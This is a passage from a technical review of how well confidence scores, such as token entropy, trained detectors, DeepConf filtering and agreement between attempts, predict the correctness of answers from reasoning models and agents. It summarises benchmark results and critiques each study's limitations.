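The largest test of trained detectors on chains of thought is Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They collected 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The detectors learned from ten datasets and faced six different ones in the test, covering maths, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. These are the average results for some of the methods:

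| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the response | 67.2% | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text, divided into steps | 67.0% | 0.148 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | Hidden states, with detailed links between steps | 65.6% | 0.175 |
| SFHS-Conv | Hidden states, in order | 65.3% | 0.165 |
| TLCC-CONV | Statistics of the token probabilities | 63.9% | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 60.3% | 0.279 |
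| PHSV | Hidden states, one step at a time | 59.8% | 0.197 |

No method had both the best AUROC and the best ECE, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between the two. The table only weakly supports this, because ETTIN-HGA had the best ECE and an AUROC just 0.2 percentage points below the highest. There is stronger evidence that complexity doesn't reliably help, since GNN-SR-Transformer ranked answers about as well as the much simpler SFHS-Conv and had a worse ECE.

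TLCC-CONV, the method closest to the simple scores, is a small neural network that uses summary statistics of the token probabilities at each step, but not the text or the hidden states. It improved on guessing by about four fifths as much as ETTIN did. The token probabilities therefore contained most of the signal that any of these methods could use on new datasets, but that signal was weak.

The benchmark does not show whether trained detectors beat the simple scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test the raw probability of the final answer or of the whole response, and they left out agreement because of the computation it requires. Some of their labels also look doubtful. They counted Magistral Small as right on only 14% of its GSM8K training questions, compared with 97% for Qwen3 14B. Unfinished responses or a problem with the answer format are more likely to explain a gap that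 large than poor arithmetic, and a detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise those failures instead of bad reasoning.

### Stopping early when entropy is low

Entropy can help determine when a model should stop reasoning. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, gave models up to four rounds of reasoning, each with up to 8,192 tokens. After the first round, they averaged the entropy of the next-token distributions, using the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the average was below a threshold, the model stopped. The threshold was the mean entropy of correct answers. They estimate that setting it takes five to ten examples.

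This saved roughly 25% to 50% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the models were right on 92% to 95% of the questions where they stopped early. The next table shows how far entropy separated right from wrong answers on that benchmark. Sharma and Chopra report this as $d$, the difference in mean entropy between right and wrong answers divided by the typical spread within each group. If entropy follows a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, $d$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

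| Model | Mean entropy, right answers (bits) | Mean entropy, wrong answers (bits) | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.40 | 0.56 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.86 | 1.03 | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 55% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Sharma and Chopra conclude that entropy becomes informative only through the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. One chat model on one benchmark can't establish this, since Llama differs from the other models in many ways. The result also applies only to entropy averaged over a long response. Plaut and colleagues found that the maximum probability of Llama 3 70B ranked direct multiple-choice answers well.

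Like entropy bins, a stopping threshold is specific to one model. Qwen's wrong answers had lower entropy than the right answers of either GPT-OSS model.

Sharma and Chopra report no loss of accuracy in their main comparison, but two of their three benchmarks had only 30 problems each. They also report two different savings figures for the same threshold method with Qwen3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 43.3% in one comparison and 24% in another.

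### Choosing between chains

Another use of token probabilities is to decide which chains should count in a vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a method called DeepConf, which scores each token by the average negative log-probability of the $k$ likeliest candidates:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

A higher value means more confidence, despite the minus sign. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69, because the logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number.

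Averaging over a whole chain can hide a short breakdown in the reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore averaged over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens and used the windows with the lowest confidence, or used only the last 2,048 tokens. They generated 512 chains per problem, kept the 10% with the highest scores and let them vote, giving more confident chains more weight. These are some of the accuracies when the score came from the end of the chain:

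| Model and maths competition | Ordinary majority vote | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |

The filter greatly improved DeepSeek's accuracy on HMMT but lowered GPT-OSS's. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem on average. Keeping 90% of the chains was safer but usually changed little. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried similar scores with 128 chains per problem and found only marginal changes to the vote, except when it kept 10% of the chains.

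These tests compare reasoning chains for the same problem. A score that works well for this may still be a poor basis for choosing which questions a system should answer, because that requires comparing confidence across easy and hard questions.

### Does token confidence only measure chain length?

Shorter reasoning chains are often more accurate than longer ones, so a confidence score can look useful just because it is lower for long chains. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16 chains for each of 500 maths problems. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong chains for the same problem and leave out chains that hit the token limit.

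| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length, shorter is better | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| Lowest average confidence over 2,048 tokens | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| The same confidence score, with the effect of length removed | 48.6% | 52.0% |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting the score from the logarithm of chain length, then subtracted that prediction from the score. The remainder did no better than guessing, and neither did the average confidence over the whole chain.

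This is partly because a longer chain has more windows, and so more chances for one of them to have low confidence. If each window had an independent 10% chance of a dip, a chain with ten windows would have a 65% chance of containing at least one. Real windows overlap, and confidence drifts slowly enough that averaging over 2,048 tokens does not smooth the dips away.

Mallappa checked this within individual chains. On MATH500, extending the examined part of the chain from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced this drop to 0.15.

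Filtering by confidence did not consistently improve on the full vote. Stopping low-confidence chains early was no better than generating fewer chains. With half the full compute on MATH500, generating fewer chains was 90.0% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

The audit does not refute the gains reported for DeepConf, which came from larger models and harder problems. It also had little data for some comparisons, since only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers. But length is easy to measure, so any new confidence score for reasoning models should outperform it.

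### Agents

An agent works in several steps, such as searching for documents, reading them and answering. As with a chain of thought, the earlier steps can make a wrong answer look certain. If each of six steps has an independent 95% chance of being right and any mistake spoils the answer, the whole task succeeds only 74% of the time. A score of 0.95 for the last step alone would overstate the chance that the answer is right.

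*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on agents that searched for information and answered within six steps. Its own method was a small network trained on 512 questions from each benchmark. The network uses the hidden states and token probabilities at every step to predict whether the final answer is wrong. The table gives AUROCs on 1,024 questions per column.

| Score | HotpotQA, Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3 8B |
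|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 71.3% | 79.8% | 66.0% |
| Sequence probability | 68.9% | 79.6% | 66.6% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 75.3% | 83.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained network | 80.8% | 90.3% | 71.9% |

The simple scores were clearly better than guessing. Semantic entropy did only about three to four percentage points better than token entropy, and it needed ten extra runs of the agent. The trained network did best, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same benchmark. Its practical benefit on StrategyQA was small. After Shi and colleagues removed the 30% of answers with the highest estimated risk, 74.7% of the rest were correct with the trained network, 74.5% with semantic entropy and 72.3% with token entropy. They tested small models on short tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

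### When token probabilities are not available

Some providers don't give users token probabilities, as the *MORABLES* results showed. Access can differ between models from the same company and change over time, so developers need to check the current documentation for the model they plan to use.

The most reliable substitute in these tests was agreement between repeated attempts, which can be measured from the final answers alone. Generating the extra attempts can be slow and expensive. In Mallappa's tests, a reasoning chain for a MATH500 problem averaged 3,761 tokens, so ten more chains would add almost 38,000. Asking the model for its confidence takes fewer tokens, but in the comparison by Zollo and colleagues, the stated confidence ranked answers less well than whole-response token probabilities did.

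Zollo and colleagues also developed a version of their method for models that return text but no token probabilities. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, converts each question and response into a list of numbers. A classifier then uses these numbers to estimate how likely another response is to give the same answer. Training the classifier requires several responses to each question but no correctness labels, and scoring a new question requires only one response. The method's average AUROC was 70.5% and its ECE 0.083, both better than the results for the reasoning models' own uncorrected token probabilities.
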